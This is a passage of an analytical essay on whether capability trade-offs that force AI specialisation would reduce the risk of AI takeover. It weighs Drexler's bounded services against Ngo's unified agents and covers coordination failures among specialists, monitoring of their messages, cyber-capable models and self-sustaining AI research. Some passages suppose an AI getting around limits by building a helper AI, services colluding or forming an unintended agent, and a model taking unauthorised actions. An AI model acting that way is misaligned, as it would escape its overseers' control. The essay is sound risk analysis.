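Only the strict form could prevent one model from having every skill at the level a takeover requires, and only if the threshold is below that level. If a takeover required only 50 in both skills, an AI would get there before the skills began to compete. People score 30 in this example, so even a threshold at twice the human level would give no protection. Under Bostrom's comparison with civilisation as a whole, a threshold well above the best individual could still matter, because a takeover might require more skill than the threshold allows.

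An AI could also get around the strict form of the threshold. If it couldn't become more persuasive without losing research ability, it could build a second AI for persuasion and keep its own skills. But it would have to make sure the second AI shared its goals, which is the same problem people have with AI. If it couldn't solve that problem, it might decide not to build a potential rival.

### Drexler's services

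The engineer Eric Drexler sees little reason to build an all-round agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects advanced AI to consist of many *services*, systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text, and that task doesn't require plans about the future of the world.

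One of these services would be developing new services. The collection as a whole could then do everything that a general agent could, and AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler says that limits on time, information and resources rule out universal competence. But his main argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on a threshold. If services can already do whatever customers want, combining all their abilities in one autonomous agent adds danger and little value.

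The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he doubts that they will stay competitive with unified agents, because many tasks are hard to divide. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how several services could share that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system.

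A threshold would weaken this last argument, because added resources would no longer benefit several skills at once above it. It would do less to weaken Ngo's claim that unified agents will eventually overtake services because their internal structure is more efficient. He accepts that a general agent could be made of modules, and objects only to requiring that people specify or understand what each module does. An agent that learned its own internal division of labour could therefore be a strong competitor even if the strict form were true of each module.

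Ngo also argues that a system of services may turn into something like an agent. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and it might tell the remaining system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Combining services for unfamiliar tasks would also require an overseer that understands the world broadly and can carry out long plans, and it could use the services for its own goals.

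Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services might together start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He also expects people to build AGI unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to and services would make it easier. He hopes that by then other services will help to control it.

In a later review, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted well, although language models had developed very differently than he expected. The record since 2019 is mixed. Companies sell AI for bounded tasks, but the same general model often does many of them, as Ngo's argument about shared faculties would suggest.

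### Could a group of specialists replace one generalist?

An overseer doesn't need to be brilliant at everything. In the toy model with $c = 1$ and a budget of 80, a strategy specialist scores 80 in strategy and 40 in hacking, still above the human score of 30. It could leave the hacking to a specialist that scores 80 in hacking, but it might not notice that specialist's mistakes.

The risk from mistakes of this kind grows with the number of handovers. Suppose a plan requires $h$ handovers between specialists, each of which succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the plan. The chance that every handover succeeds is $p^h$.

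| Handovers | Each succeeds 99% of the time | Each succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

A generalist avoids these handovers, so it has a big advantage in long plans that combine several skills at every step. But specialists could check one another's work and try again after an error, and most plans can still succeed after a few failures. Armies and companies get a lot done with specialists who communicate much more slowly than computers do.

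Bostrom attributes human success to slightly better mental faculties that allowed better cultural transmission. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why we should credit general intelligence, when a better ability to store and communicate information may have been what helped us. If so, a group of specialists that shared information well might be more powerful than its members' individual abilities suggest.

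Groups of specialists give people more chances to notice a plot, because the specialists have to exchange messages that people can monitor, whereas a generalist can do all its planning internally. Drexler also wants diverse, independent systems to review and test one another, and thinks developers can readily disrupt collusion between them. This approach works less well if one company trains all its specialists from the same original model, since they may share flaws.

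A threshold would probably make takeover harder, because specialised systems would have to coordinate and could fail to. Even a strict threshold wouldn't make takeover impossible. People could also coordinate the systems, if a government or a criminal gang used one to plan an attack and another to carry it out.

### Dangers that need only one skill

Developers already judge some dangers one domain at a time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company's first model to do so. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic also judges its models' biological and chemical capabilities separately from their other skills.

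Astra is a generalist, so its rating isn't evidence that AI is specialising. But a model could meet OpenAI's description without being good at persuasion or business. A specialist with the same hacking ability would be just as dangerous to a hospital's computers. A threshold at a high level of general ability wouldn't stop anyone from building such a specialist, because even the strict form allows specialists to keep improving.

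A specialist in hacking might even be harder to trust with that skill. If judging what people want were one of the abilities that competed with hacking, the strict form would imply that the best hackers were poor judges of what people want. This is speculative, but it matters because misuse is not the only risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed its extra safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

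How far one skill could take an AI is less clear. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried about narrow systems that can outperform everyone else in finance or war, because a hedge fund or an army could use one to gain power in other areas before anyone stopped it. Another replied that if one trader began to win everything, governments would close the electronic markets and make people sign for their shares in person. This is a good reply for finance, where a trader can only profit while others keep trading, but it is much weaker for weapons, because victims can't end a war by refusing to take part.

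Drexler adds a slower danger, AI services that are seductive or addictive. AI already helps make games more addictive and choose messages for their appeal rather than their truth. A system could do this very well without being able to plan a takeover, and the people it harmed might welcome it.

### Could skill at AI research sustain itself?

AI research is a special case because a specialist in it could help build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn find better algorithms. The loop requires only the ability to improve algorithms, so that ability could in principle grow at an accelerating rate while the system's usefulness to the wider economy grew slowly.

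They call the acceleration *self-sustaining* if it continues without more researchers, more training compute or any other added input. With their estimates, this happens when

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, roughly the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. They take it to be about 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have been tripling every year. $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. If $r$ is about 1, the product exceeds 1 only when each point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

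To see how close AI is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.6. At 15% per point, they would be about nine times as productive.

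The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The engineers may have overestimated their gains, and research also depends on computing power for experiments, so total research effort rises less than the engineers' productivity. But the return per point seems to be increasing, so the recent value could be much higher than the average over 16 points. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running its models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but could become so soon.

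These figures come from general-purpose models. If abilities competed, the feedback could be stronger in a research specialist. Above the threshold in the toy model, with $c = 0$, each extra unit of budget adds one point to a specialist's research skill but only half a point to a balanced generalist's. In this respect, a threshold could make rapid self-improvement easier to start.

A narrow specialist might also stall sooner. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the second process needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts for this reason, each ending when the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck.

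Research requires a mixture of skills. Recent models have beaten people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but have done badly at complex debugging. If improving one of these skills made a model worse at the other, a developer could use several specialist models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement in this way, as a loop involving a whole research system that includes the AI models and the processes for evaluating, training and deploying their successors. The strength of the feedback and the delay before an improvement speeds up research then depend on the whole system. People can remain heavily involved, provided the system evaluates and uses the AI's contributions efficiently.

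Rapid progress in AI research might not spread to other abilities. Broad abilities will lag if each improvement in algorithms helps them less than the last, for example because good data on other subjects are scarce. But a narrow system could discover a method for learning from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. The strict form of the threshold would stop one model from absorbing all of these gains, but a research specialist could still produce a new specialist for each domain. Self-improvement could therefore still lead to a full set of dangerous skills.

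### Would specialised systems be easier to make safe?

A narrower system is easier to test because its builders know what it is for. Drexler points out that developers can extensively test a stable product with a specific purpose before release, and can restrict the information and resources it receives. Neither is easy with a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. If hacking ability were confined to a separate model, the developer could restrict access to that model without disrupting the work of accountants and biologists.

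On the other hand, there would be many more systems to assess, and judging even one domain takes time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI needed another 25 days of evidence and evaluations to decide that the model had reached it. Testers would also have to study how specialists behave together, since harmless services can form a dangerous combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of systems.

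Evaluators would also lose a useful warning sign. While scores on different tests rise together, a high overall score is a reason to check for dangerous skills. If two scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.73, Epoch AI's median for leading models, knowing one score reduces the uncertainty about the other by about a third. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is only 2%. An unremarkable chatbot could then be exceptional at designing toxins, and a good safety result in one domain would be weak evidence of safety in another. Regulators who used general scores to choose which models to test would miss the most dangerous specialists.
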